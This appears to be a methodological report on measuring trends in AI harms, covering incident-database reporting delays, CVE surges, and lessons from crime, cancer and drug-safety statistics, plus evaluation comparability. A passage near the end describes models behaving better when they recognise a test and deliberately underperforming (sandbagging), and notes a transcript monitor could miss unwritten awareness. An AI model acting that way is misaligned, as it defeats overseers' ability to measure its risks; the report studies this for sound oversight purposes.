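Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the reporting delays for incidents involving self-driving cars. If its parameters are in days, they imply that half of the incidents that ever reach the AI Incident Database do so within about 17 days, 59% within 30 days and 82% within six months. If the database holds 6 incidents from about 30 days ago, the expected final number is 6 ÷ 0.59, or about 10. The division also magnifies chance variation. A count of 6 is compatible with an average from about 2 to 13, so the corrected figure could lie between about 4 and 22. For deepfakes, the correction multiplies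 the latest month's count by as much as five, so one extra news story can add five incidents to the estimate.

Recent reporting delays look shorter than they are, because an incident from last month that will surface in a year is not yet in the data. The paper gives a median delay of one day for deepfake incidents after 2021, while many from before 2019 took several years to appear. Journalists and editors may well have become faster, but some slow reports of recent incidents have not arrived yet. An analyst can allow for this by modelling only the delays there has been time to observe.

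Editors can also change the pattern of reporting delays suddenly, as the AI Incident Database's editors did when they searched through past coverage in the Kosovo press. Counting each period's incidents after the same amount of time has passed, as in the invented registration, avoids the need for a delay curve, but it works only if the share of incidents reported late stays about the same.

### Correcting for changes in reporting

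Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database: it must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's scope. The pass rates multiply, so if each one rose by 5%, the recorded count would rise by 34% with no change in harm, and the change at any one filter would be easy to miss.

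The share of incidents that gets recorded can also fall. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute the AI Incident Database's low intake in 2022 to limits in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. The 50% yearly growth that Booth reported from 2022 to 2024 starts from that low year, so it may overstate the rise in incidents.

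One common correction adds a measure of public attention to the regression:

**log(expected reports) = log(exposure) + a + b × time + c × attention**

The analyst then reads b as growth that neither use nor attention explains. Abraham and colleagues measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake" and estimated that a typical upswing in searches was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents. Their standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 4.2, so attention might have had no effect on the count or might have quadrupled it.

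Harm also causes attention, which is a worse problem than imprecision. Suppose the risk per use doubles, victims speak to journalists, searches surge and recorded incidents double. If earlier surges of that size also came with twice as many reports, the regression will attribute the whole increase to attention, and the adjusted series will be flat even though the risk rose. The more closely a measure of attention follows harm, the more of a real rise the correction will remove. A body can reduce the problem by choosing a measure that harm barely affects, such as coverage of product launches. It should also publish the figures with and without the correction, since a rise that appears in only one version is not yet established.

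A body can also compare its count with a series that has the same reporting bias. Suppose it counts voice-clone frauds using reports from a fraud service and newspapers, which also report ordinary telephone fraud. If a yearly survey of victims shows that ordinary fraud was stable, but reports of it rose by 20%, then reporting probably improved by about 20%. The body can divide the later count of voice-clone frauds by 1.2 before comparing it with the earlier count.

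Different types of AI incident can serve as rough comparisons for one another. Booth notes that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harmful interactions between people and chatbots rose. A general surge of interest in AI should have increased reports of all these types. But interest also moves between topics. Chen and colleagues found that coverage of robots declined sharply after 2018 while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing, and they suspected that journalists had shifted their focus.

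A comparison series also misleads if the hazard affects it. If criminals use AI to write better scripts for ordinary telephone fraud, both series will rise, and dividing one by the other will hide a real increase. If criminals abandon ordinary fraud for voice cloning, the comparison series will fall, and the ratio will exaggerate the increase.

When nobody can measure the change in reporting, the analyst can still calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the opening example, suppose experts agree only that the database caught between 8% and 15% of harms in each year. Total harm then grew by a factor between 1.3 and 4.5, while harm per use changed by a factor between 0.64 and 2.25. The body could report that total harm rose, but it could not say whether the system became more dangerous.

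*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests bounds of this general kind, along with a summary called the E-value. The E-value is how strongly a hidden confounder would have to be associated with both the suspected cause and the outcome to explain a result away. For a ratio of 1.2, it is 1.2 + √(1.2 × 0.2), or about 1.7. The E-value is the wrong measure for a change in reporting, because such a change multiplies the count directly. A 20% increase in the reporting rate is enough to produce a ratio of 1.2, so quoting 1.7 would make the finding look more robust than it is.

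### A test on self-driving cars

In California, media counts of self-driving incidents can be checked against a better record. State law requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report any collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports, month by month, with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. They say the two records overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.

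The two series were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Assuming that media reports lag by two months raised it only to 0.199, which is still compatible with chance. The team also sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to its level and recent trend. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.062. An algorithm found three change-points in the media series and five in the collision reports, but only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024.

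Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had at most four incidents a month, and its monthly count had an average of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75 over the whole period. With an average that low, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.62. So little of the variation was real that even a perfect record of collisions could have had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the count. The phases could not match well either, because the media series had no incidents in 54% of months, which put those months in a phase that no month of collision reports entered. The two sources also cover different things, since the database includes incidents outside California and Teslas under human supervision. The comparison is good evidence against drawing conclusions from monthly changes in a sparse media count, but weaker evidence against using yearly totals for a more common type of incident.

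The clearest case is Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, while incidents in the media series rose slightly over the following six months. The media rise was small enough to be chance, but the database showed no drop even though several collisions a month had stopped. Abraham and colleagues did not correct for attention in the car data, on the grounds that media spikes after crashes are brief. The Cruise episode makes that choice look doubtful.

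The paper also divided incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, which the paper says suggests that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, drives the incident counts.

The data do not establish that decline, because its p-value of 0.274 is far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval implied by that p-value for the change over four years runs from a fall of about 3.1 incidents per million miles to a rise of 0.9, which would be more than half the average rate. The estimate also comes from a straight line fitted to the monthly rates, which, unlike a regression with an offset, gives a month with few miles as much weight as a busy one. The raw count was flat over those four years,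 so there was no rise to attribute to deployment.

Even the direction of the raw trend depends on how incidents are dated. When they are dated by when they happened, the series since 2014 rises by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007), but an earlier version dated by news reports declined. Another appendix reports nearly the same upward slope, 0.006 incidents a month, with a p-value of 0.775. The paper attributes the mismatch to the different time scales it used, but changing the scale cannot change a p-value. Given how much the monthly counts vary, 0.007 looks closer to the correct value. A monitoring body should state which date it counts by and publish its code so that outsiders can resolve such questions.

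### Twice as many software flaws

AI has increased the detection of software security flaws. When someone discloses a flaw that attackers might use, an authorised organisation gives it a public identifier, known as a CVE. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 CVEs between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Many of these flaws must have been in the code for years, so the count reflects how hard people are looking.

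VulnCheck also puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4% or so, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). At that share, when the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. If AI had turned up only flaws that attackers ignore, the number exploited would have stayed level and the share would have halved. The figures below combine Cornelißen's totals with the 2025 number from BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report*.

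| | 2025 | 2026, to 13 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 100,222 | +108% |
| Flaws newly listed as exploited | 884 | 1,363 | +54% |
| Exploited ÷ recorded | 1.8% | 1.4% | −26% |

The share has therefore been steady only within 2026, and it is lower than in 2025. Recorded flaws grew about twice as fast as exploited ones, which is consistent with better detection being the main cause of the surge. But the number of exploited flaws also grew, and people defending computer networks have to deal with that number. Google's separate and much narrower count also rose. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

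VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If the November total follows the same rules, VulnCheck added nearly 870 more in the next four and a half months, or about 195 a month, more than double the earlier rate. Attackers may have started to catch up with the growing number of disclosures. VulnCheck may also have worked through a backlog, since a flaw enters the figures when somebody lists it, not when the attack happens.

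Many of the flaws that attackers begin to exploit in one year were disclosed in earlier years, so the 1.4% also shouldn't be read as the chance that a given new flaw will be exploited. Of the 884 for 2025, only 422 were disclosed that year, and CyberScoop used this smaller number to report that attackers had exploited 1% of the year's flaws. Exploitation often comes months after disclosure, so a burst of new records lowers the ratio at first even if attackers eventually exploit as large a share as before.

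Comparing flaws at the same age avoids this. Garrity found that of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited roughly 200 within 31 days, close to the figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. Up to the middle of 2026, there were many more disclosures, but the number of flaws exploited that quickly had barely risen.

A more alarming statistic in the same report is that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Growth in disclosures could account for some of that fall. Suppose each year's batch of disclosed flaws includes ten that attackers exploit at once and ten that they exploit a year later. If the batch stays the same size, half of the flaws exploited each year are quick cases. If the batch doubles, attackers exploit twenty new flaws at once that year and only ten from the year before, so two-thirds are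 quick cases, even though no flaw has become easier to exploit.

The surge in records has causes other than AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions organisations clearing backlogs and the growth of security advisories on GitHub. More organisations can now issue identifiers, and Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, gives this as a large part of its reason for never dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. Counting rules also affect the total. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, gives identifiers to bugs that may not be security flaws, and Jericho's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) ranks it third among issuers for 2025. VulnCheck's view that AI drives most of the increase is an expert judgement, not a count. Garrity could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, about 3% of those disclosed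 in the first half of 2026, though many researchers probably don't say which tools they used.

Better detection can be mistakenly counted as harm. In July 2026 the OECD's monitor created an event titled *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026*. Its summary combines the doubling in discovered flaws with break-ins at organisations including the AI company Hugging Face. The break-ins are harms, but the doubling mostly reflects people looking harder for flaws. A monitoring body should report break-ins and discovered flaws as separate series.

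### What developers would have to supply

Outsiders can estimate use and reporting only roughly, while AI developers hold records of both. These are the data that would replace the weakest guesses:

| Data from the developer | What it would replace |
|---|---|
| Monthly uses by product, country and type of task, including hours of work by AI agents | Proxies such as accounts or downloads |
| The number of uses in which the harm could have happened, such as conversations about self-harm | Total use as the denominator |
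| Dates on which each harm happened, came to light and entered the record | Delay curves based on news stories |
| Dates and details of every change to monitoring or complaint systems | Search interest as a guide to reporting |
| Failures that someone caught before they did damage | Silence about safeguards that worked |
| Harm found in a random sample of uses | Reliance on victims and journalists |

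The random sample would help most, because it does not depend on anyone complaining. If harm occurs in 1 use in 1,000, a yearly sample of 250,000 uses would contain about 250 harms, just enough to tell a 20% rise from no change. For a harm that occurs in 2 uses in 100,000, the sample would need 12.5 million uses. People could not read that many, so developers would need classifiers, with human checks on both the flagged and the unflagged cases. Some harms also leave no trace in the developer's logs, such as a fraud that a criminal carries out with a cloned voice after closing the program.

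*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure leads to harm. Records of near misses, in which safeguards catch a failure before it causes harm, make it possible to track the two separately. If failures double while safeguards catch more of them, the harm rate may stay flat, but a regulator would want to know how much now depends on the safeguards. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses.

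Counts of abuse that a company detects are a poor substitute for these data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cautions that such disclosures depend on how much the company invests in detection and include harms it prevented. A company that doubles its safety team may therefore report more abuse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, has a similar problem, because vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it. If regulators punish high counts, they will encourage companies to look less carefully. The duty to report therefore has to apply to every large developer and come with outside audits.

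Booth points out that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models require developers to report only the most serious incidents. California's rules for self-driving cars are a better example because they require companies to report both collisions and miles driven.

If a developer considers its usage figures commercially sensitive, it could publish an index of use with the first month set to 100, since a trend claim about one product needs only the growth in use. The monitoring body would need absolute numbers only to combine figures from several companies, and it could keep those confidential and publish the total.

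## How official statisticians handle figures that depend on reporting

Police forces, cancer registries and drug regulators all publish counts that depend on other people reporting events. Statisticians in the three fields have settled on different remedies for this problem, each in use for several decades.

### Police-recorded crime

A crime enters the police figures for England and Wales when a victim or witness reports an event to the police and they decide that it counts as a crime under the Home Office's rules. The 43 territorial forces and the British Transport Police send their records to the Home Office, which checks them and passes only the totals, not the individual records, to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) for publication.

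If the police start to record a larger share of the crimes people report, the published figure rises even when crime does not. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, measures that share by sampling reports and checking whether a crime record followed. Its *How effectively do the police record crime?* estimates that forces recorded 66.9% of reported violent crime in 2014 and 93.6% in 2023–25. That improvement alone would raise recorded violence by 40%. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official figures, cautions that inspections before and after 2023 are not comparable because the counting rules changed that year. Inspections under the older rules had put the share for violence at 90%, which would still raise recorded violence by about a third.

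The second measure is the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Each year interviewers ask more than 30,000 people aged 16 and over what happened to them in the previous 12 months, including anything they never reported. Trained coders read a description of each incident and decide what crime it was, if any, so respondents do not need to know the legal name of an offence. Interviewers also ask whether the police found out about the incident. For offences that both sources cover, statisticians can then divide the number the police recorded by the number that victims say the police knew about. If both sources were perfect, the ratio would be 1.

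The ratio fell from 0.87 in 2006–07 to 0.70 in 2011–12, which suggested that recorded crime had fallen partly because police were recording a smaller share of crimes. Some forces had performance targets that gave officers a reason to record fewer crimes. According to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014), serving and former officers told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated the figures. Sir Andrew Dilnot, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, told the Public Administration Select Committee that officials had raised concerns for years about the lack of regular audits since 2007–08.

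In January 2014 the Authority withdrew the National Statistics designation, a quality mark for figures that meet its code of practice, from police recorded crime. Its assessment found "accumulating evidence" that the underlying data might be unreliable (quoted in Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, *Police crime figures can't be trusted*). The Authority set 16 requirements for regaining the designation, and a year later, in *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, the National Statistician reported good progress (Pullinger, 2015). As of its bulletin of 22 October 2026, the Office for National Statistics still publishes recorded crime without the designation, now called accreditation.

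The inspectorate's return did improve recording. Cleveland Police, for example, went from recording 83.4% of reported crime in 2018 to 96.4% a few years later. But the improvement also pushed up the national count for years, so the remedy itself spoiled the trend. Assault with injury shows how far the two sources can part. Francis and Walby (2025), in *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime*, matched the definitions and kept only the survey incidents that the police knew about:

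| Assaults with injury | 2013–14 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by police | 321,034 | 569,719 | +77% |
| Known to police, according to the survey | 363,103 | 191,543 | −47% |
| Ratio | 0.88 | 2.97 | ×3.4 |

(The paper's text gives the survey's fall as 53%, but its own figures yield 47%.)

Better recording cannot explain all of this. If the share of violence that was recorded rose from 67% to 90%, that would have increased the ratio by a factor of about 1.3, leaving a factor of 2.5 unexplained. Since 2015 the police have also had to count reports from professionals such as doctors and social workers, which probably added some cases. HMICFRS found that forces record 2.3% of crimes unnecessarily, sometimes "just in case", which is too few to affect the ratio much.

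The survey has gaps of its own. *Exploring diverging trends between the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2024) puts the ratio for all violence at 2.64 in the year to March 2024, with an interval of 2.06 to 3.68. Adding an estimate for children, whom the main survey leaves out, would cut it to 2.01. The survey also caps the number of repeat incidents it counts for each victim, so that a few people with very many incidents do not have a large effect on the total. Removing the cap would cut the ratio to 1.44. These gaps help to explain why the survey's figure is low, but they cannot explain a growing difference if they stay the same size. *Conflicting trends and volume estimates in violent crime* (Francis and Walby, 2026) confirms that the survey's downward trend remains without the cap.

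Non-response was one weakness that did grow. The survey's response rate was about 73% until 2017–18 but only 42% in 2022–23. Francis and Walby argue that people who never answer the door are more likely to be victims, and they regard the true trend as uncertain. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) records that the survey lost its own accreditation over response rates. The survey has since regained it. The response rate had recovered only to 48% by the year to March 2026, but the ONS says the lower rate has had little effect on reliability.

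The regulator's review also cites a third source, research from Cardiff University, in which violence-related visits to emergency departments followed the survey's trend rather than the trend in police figures. Hospitals have no stake in how police record crime, and their counts do not depend on people agreeing to an interview. Violence therefore probably fell, though perhaps by less than the survey indicates.

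The ONS now names a preferred source for each type of crime. It uses the survey for violence, theft and fraud, and police records for homicide, weapons offences and robbery, where the survey finds too few victims. Even the preferred source can be misleading when guidance on recording changes. Recorded robbery rose 10% in the year to June 2026, while robbery of personal property fell 7%. The rise came from robbery of businesses, which increased 67% after the Home Office clarified in April 2025 that a thief who threatens shop staff commits robbery. The ONS explains this beside the figure, so a reader of the bulletin is unlikely to mistake the rise for a crime wave.

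### Cancer registries

American hospitals, laboratories and doctors must report each cancer they diagnose to a regional registry, which sends its records to the National Cancer Institute. Registries first submit a year's cases 22 months after that year ends. Cases from 2023, for example, reached the institute in November 2025 and the public in April 2026. Each later submission updates every earlier year as registries find new cases or discover that two records concern the same person. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Incidence Rates Adjusted for Reporting Delay* puts the shortfall in the latest year's figures at about 4% on average.

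A shortfall of that size can create a false decline, because the latest year is always the least complete. Early figures showed lung cancer among white American men falling by 4.1% between 1982 and 1983, from 82.7 to 79.3 cases per 100,000. Researchers had been waiting for such a fall, since smoking had already declined. Later submissions raised the 1982 rate to 83.8 and the 1983 rate to 82.2 (Clegg, Feuer and colleagues, 2002, *Impact of Reporting Delay and Reporting Error on Cancer Incidence Rates*), so the real fall was less than half as large as the early figures showed.

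The adjustment works because the registries have kept every old version of their counts. For each past year of diagnosis, analysts can see how much the count changed from one submission to the next. Suppose a count typically grows by 6% at the second submission, by 2% at the third and by 1% in total after that. The correction factor for a first count is then 1.06 × 1.02 × 1.01, or about 1.09. After the second submission, the factor is only 1.02 × 1.01, or about 1.03, so the correction shrinks with each submission.

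A statistical model estimates these changes, including deletions as well as additions. The factors differ by type of cancer, registry, age group, race, ethnicity and year of diagnosis. Analysts weight each recorded case by its factor, which is slightly more than one, and calculate the rate per 100,000 people from the enlarged total.

Melanoma, a skin cancer, needs one of the largest corrections because doctors often diagnose it outside hospitals. Registries first reported 1,817 melanomas among white patients for 1981, but the total eventually reached 2,048. For 1998, Clegg and colleagues estimated that the first count of 3,862 should be raised by 14%, to about 4,400. The correction also changed the apparent trend. The unadjusted rate for white men seemed to fall by 4.2% a year after 1996, though the interval ran from −11.1% to +3.3%. The adjusted rate rose by 4.1% a year from 1981 onward,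 with an interval from 3.8% to 4.4%.

Clegg and colleagues tested 36 versions of the melanoma model by fitting each one to submissions up to 1998 and predicting what the registries would report in 2000. They used the prediction errors to choose between the versions. A monitoring body that corrects AI incident counts for delay could run the same test on its own archive.

The method assumes that future corrections will resemble past ones. In 1993, however, registries deleted an unusually large number of melanomas from earlier years, probably because they had reclassified patients of unknown race. Analysts now remove such obvious outliers before fitting the model. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Delay-Adjusted Rates in SEER\*Stat*, the published intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if the correction factors were known exactly.

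Delay adjustment can add only cases that will eventually be reported. In 2020 the pandemic disrupted medical care and diagnoses dropped sharply. *Delay Adjustment* (2026), from NAACCR, the association of North American cancer registries, explains that the model starts from the first count and predicts only its later percentage growth, so it leaves that drop in place. The adjusted figure is correct as a rate of diagnosis but too low as a measure of how many people had cancer in 2020.

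### Suspected drug side effects

Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can use it to report any reaction they suspect a medicine caused, and drug companies have to pass on the reports they receive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a similar system. Staff in both countries search the reports for reactions that the drug trials were too small or too short to reveal.

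Both agencies warn that the number of reports does not show how common a side effect is. People can report a mere suspicion, so some reports describe illnesses that would have happened anyway. The reports also do not show how many people took the drug, and most reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. When so few reactions are reported, a small change in reporting behaviour can change the count a lot. If the reported share rises from 6% to 12%, the count doubles, while a rise from 90% to 96% would increase it by only 7%.

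Analysts partly avoid the missing denominator by comparing drugs with one another. Disproportionality statistics measure whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. The simplest is the proportional reporting ratio. In this invented example, a new drug has 1,000 reports:

| | Liver damage | Other reactions | Share with liver damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 3% |
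| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |

The ratio is 3% ÷ 1%, or 3, with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 4.3. A common rule flags a drug for investigation if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation according to a standard statistical test. If twice as many people take the drug, or doctors report all its reactions twice as often, the counts of 30 and 970 both double and the ratio stays at 3.

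Investigators use the ratio to decide which possible side effects to examine, but they need medical records or a trial to estimate the risk. A ratio of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk of liver damage. If the manufacturer reduced the drug's other side effects and reports of them halved, the ratio would rise to almost 6 even though the risk of liver damage had not changed.

Publicity can distort even the ratio, because it usually concerns a particular drug and a particular reaction. If a television programme about the new drug and liver damage prompts 60 people to report old cases, the ratio rises from 3 to 8.5. If the programme is about headaches instead and prompts 1,000 reports of them, liver damage falls to 1.5% of the drug's reports, the ratio drops to 1.5, and the drug is no longer flagged for liver damage.

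An extreme case occurred in New Zealand after a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of a thyroid tablet in 2007. The authorities had received 14 reports of side effects from the tablet in 30 years. In the 18 months after the change they received more than 1,400, a roughly 2,000-fold increase in the yearly rate, although tests showed that the active ingredient was unchanged. Researchers at the University of Auckland later found that reports of particular symptoms rose after television coverage mentioned them. A 2,000-fold rise in harm is not credible, though some patients may have reacted to the new tablet, and worry can itself produce symptoms.

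These systems still work well as alarms. In 1999, 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants led US health officials to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine. Officials then used studies that compared vaccinated with unvaccinated infants to confirm the danger and measure the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

### Which remedies suit AI

AI incident databases currently most resemble side-effect reporting systems. They collect suspicions, miss most events and receive more reports after publicity, so their operators should treat a cluster of reports as a reason to investigate. Disproportionality statistics could help them choose what to investigate. An analyst could compare the share of one chatbot's incidents that involve self-harm with the share for all other chatbots, which would cancel out differences in popularity. This requires entries that name the product and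 use consistent categories. It also works less well with a handful of large products than with thousands of drugs, because one scandal could dominate the comparison group.

A survey of users could count AI incidents whether or not they were reported, as the crime survey does for crime. It should likewise ask respondents what happened and leave classification to coders. Fraud victims can describe a caller who sounded like their daughter and say that they sent money, but few know whether the voice was synthetic. The survey should also ask victims whom they told. If 10% reported the fraud one year and 15% the next, the monitoring body would have a direct estimate of how much reporting had changed, which attention measures such as search volume cannot give.

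A survey could not reliably track rare harms. If one adult in 1,000 suffers a given harm each year, a survey of 30,000 adults would include about 30 victims, and that number would have to rise by about 60% before chance became an unlikely explanation. The crime survey has the same difficulty with robbery. A survey also cannot interview people who died after a chatbot encouraged suicide, so those cases need a separate register, as homicides do.

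Survey estimates also depend on whether people can answer privately. For the year to March 2023, the Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated about 491,000 victims of domestic abuse involving force from its private, self-completed questionnaire, but only 72,000 victims of domestic violence from answers given to an interviewer. People may be just as reluctant to tell a stranger about a sexual deepfake or a relationship with a chatbot, so a survey of AI harms should let them answer privately from the start.

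Surveys of firms could measure harms to organisations, as Britain's Cyber Security Breaches Survey does for cybercrime. It found that 19% of businesses had been victims in the past year. But neither users nor firms can report a harm they do not notice. A job applicant rejected by a faulty screening model usually receives only an ordinary rejection letter. To measure that kind of harm, researchers have to test the decisions themselves, for example by submitting matched applications that differ in one respect.

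Mandatory reports from developers could serve the same purpose as cancer registry data if the law set a deadline and required developers to resubmit every earlier year's figures with the new ones. The monitoring body would have to keep each version. It could not use a delay model at first, because such models are fitted to old cases, and registries were still correcting their 1981 melanoma counts in 2000. An AI register that opened in 2027 would have no data on five-year delays until 2032, by which time the products might have changed completely. It is safer to start by comparing counts taken the same length of time after each year ended.

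Cancer registries also benefit from a fairly firm definition of a case. A pathologist can usually confirm a melanoma, but no laboratory test can show whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Developers would have to judge such cases, and their judgements might shift with legal advice or public pressure. A register should therefore begin with events that an outsider can verify, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's data, and record disputed cases in a separate series.

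Police recording shows why a legal duty to report also needs auditors. An auditor could randomly sample complaints from a developer's files and check what share of those that met the legal definition reached the regulator. That share will probably rise in the first few years as companies learn the rules, and the count will rise with it. If audits start only after doubts arise, as the police audits did in 2014, nobody can work out how much of the earlier trend was real. Audits should begin in the register's first year, and the regulator should publish the audited share next to every count. The auditor should also look for incidents that developers reported unnecessarily, since a company that fears a fine for missing an incident may report everything.

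## Comparing test results across models and years

A body that tests AI models itself must keep the test comparable from one model to the next, though it has no missing reports to estimate. A score depends on the tasks, the instructions and tools the testers supply, and the computing budget, as well as on the model. A testing team may change all of these over two or three years.

### Why a score can change when the model hasn't

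Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 tasks, or 40%. The testers then find that ten of the unsolved tasks are broken and remove them. The next model also solves 20 tasks, but out of 40, so it scores 50%. Rescoring the older model on the remaining 40 tasks would remove this false rise, because it would also score 50%. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI completes software tasks, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it sometimes has to fix tasks partway through an evaluation.

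Better tools can raise a score too. Testers usually place a model inside a scaffold, software that lets it run programs, search files and retry after a mistake. When the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that a basic scaffold used. A testing body that improved its scaffold but kept the same token limit would therefore have effectively given later models a higher limit.

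The choice of models matters most for charts that plot the best result so far. Suppose every model truly succeeds half the time, and each measured score has an independent standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of five points. The best of two models will score about 53% on average, and the best of ten about 58%. An organization that tests two models one year and ten the next would probably report a rise of around five points due entirely to chance.

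Results from behavioural tests can also mislead because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves on 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 5% of those it does. If the share it recognises rises from 10% to 60%, measured misbehaviour falls from 18.5% to 11%, and the model looks safer even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

In a test of dangerous abilities, a model might instead underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The monitor read only what the models wrote, so it would have missed a model that noticed without writing it down.

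### The eight-month doubling

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers large language models released between 2022 and October 2025. It doesn't name the models or their developers in its own results, because the aim is to show trends rather than compare companies. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the selection of models changed, or compare a model's score with another tester's score for the same model. Labeling each model with the same code in every chart would let them check the selection, though not compare scores across testers. The codes would reveal little more about the models' identities, since the charts already plot release dates.

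Staff calculate a model's success rate on each task, normally from ten attempts, and then average over the tasks. The standard error is the standard deviation of those task-level rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be 8 points. Where the charts have error bars, they generally show this standard error, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide. Running each task 100 times instead of ten would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 25 tasks.

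These bars can also make a real difference between two models look like chance. In the same example, suppose a newer model scores 12 points higher than an older one. If the analyst treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so the rise could easily be chance. But both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so the analyst can get a more precise estimate by subtracting the scores task by task. If those differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is only 4 points, and the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 4 to 20. This method works only if the tasks did not change between the two tests.

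The best-known trend in the UK AI Security Institute's report is the growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete half the time. Length means how long a task would take a human expert, which the Institute based on experts' estimates instead of timing people. It was under ten minutes at the start of 2023 and had passed an hour by the middle of 2025, and the Institute estimates that it doubles roughly every eight months. A rise from exactly ten minutes to exactly an hour over that period would imply a doubling about every 11 months, so the estimate depends a good deal on how far below ten minutes the series began and how far above an hour it ended.

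The main text calls eight months an "estimated upper bound", which presumably means the true doubling time is eight months or less. The executive summary leaves out that qualification, and the text gives no interval.

One of the Institute's choices suggests that growth was faster than it measured. For some models released before 2025, staff tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. If the later versions were better, some early scores are too high and the rise looks too gradual. The Institute also warns that it may underestimate what models can do, because it doesn't always build a custom scaffold or use as much computing power as it could. That would lower the scores, but it would affect the trend only if the shortfall changed over time.

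### METR's time horizons

The Institute took its measure of task length from METR. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. It isn't how long the model can work. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To calculate a horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task against the clock and averages the successful times. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and analysts fit a curve to the results:

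**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)**

If a model has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1, the curve gives it an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a 2-hour task and 20% on an 8-hour task. These percentages are averages over different tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

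*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

An increase from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months. This can be consistent with the 3.6-month figure, since a trend fitted to many models can differ from a line between two points. But the one-hour figure came from the original tasks, so the two-point comparison also includes any difference between the old and new tasks.

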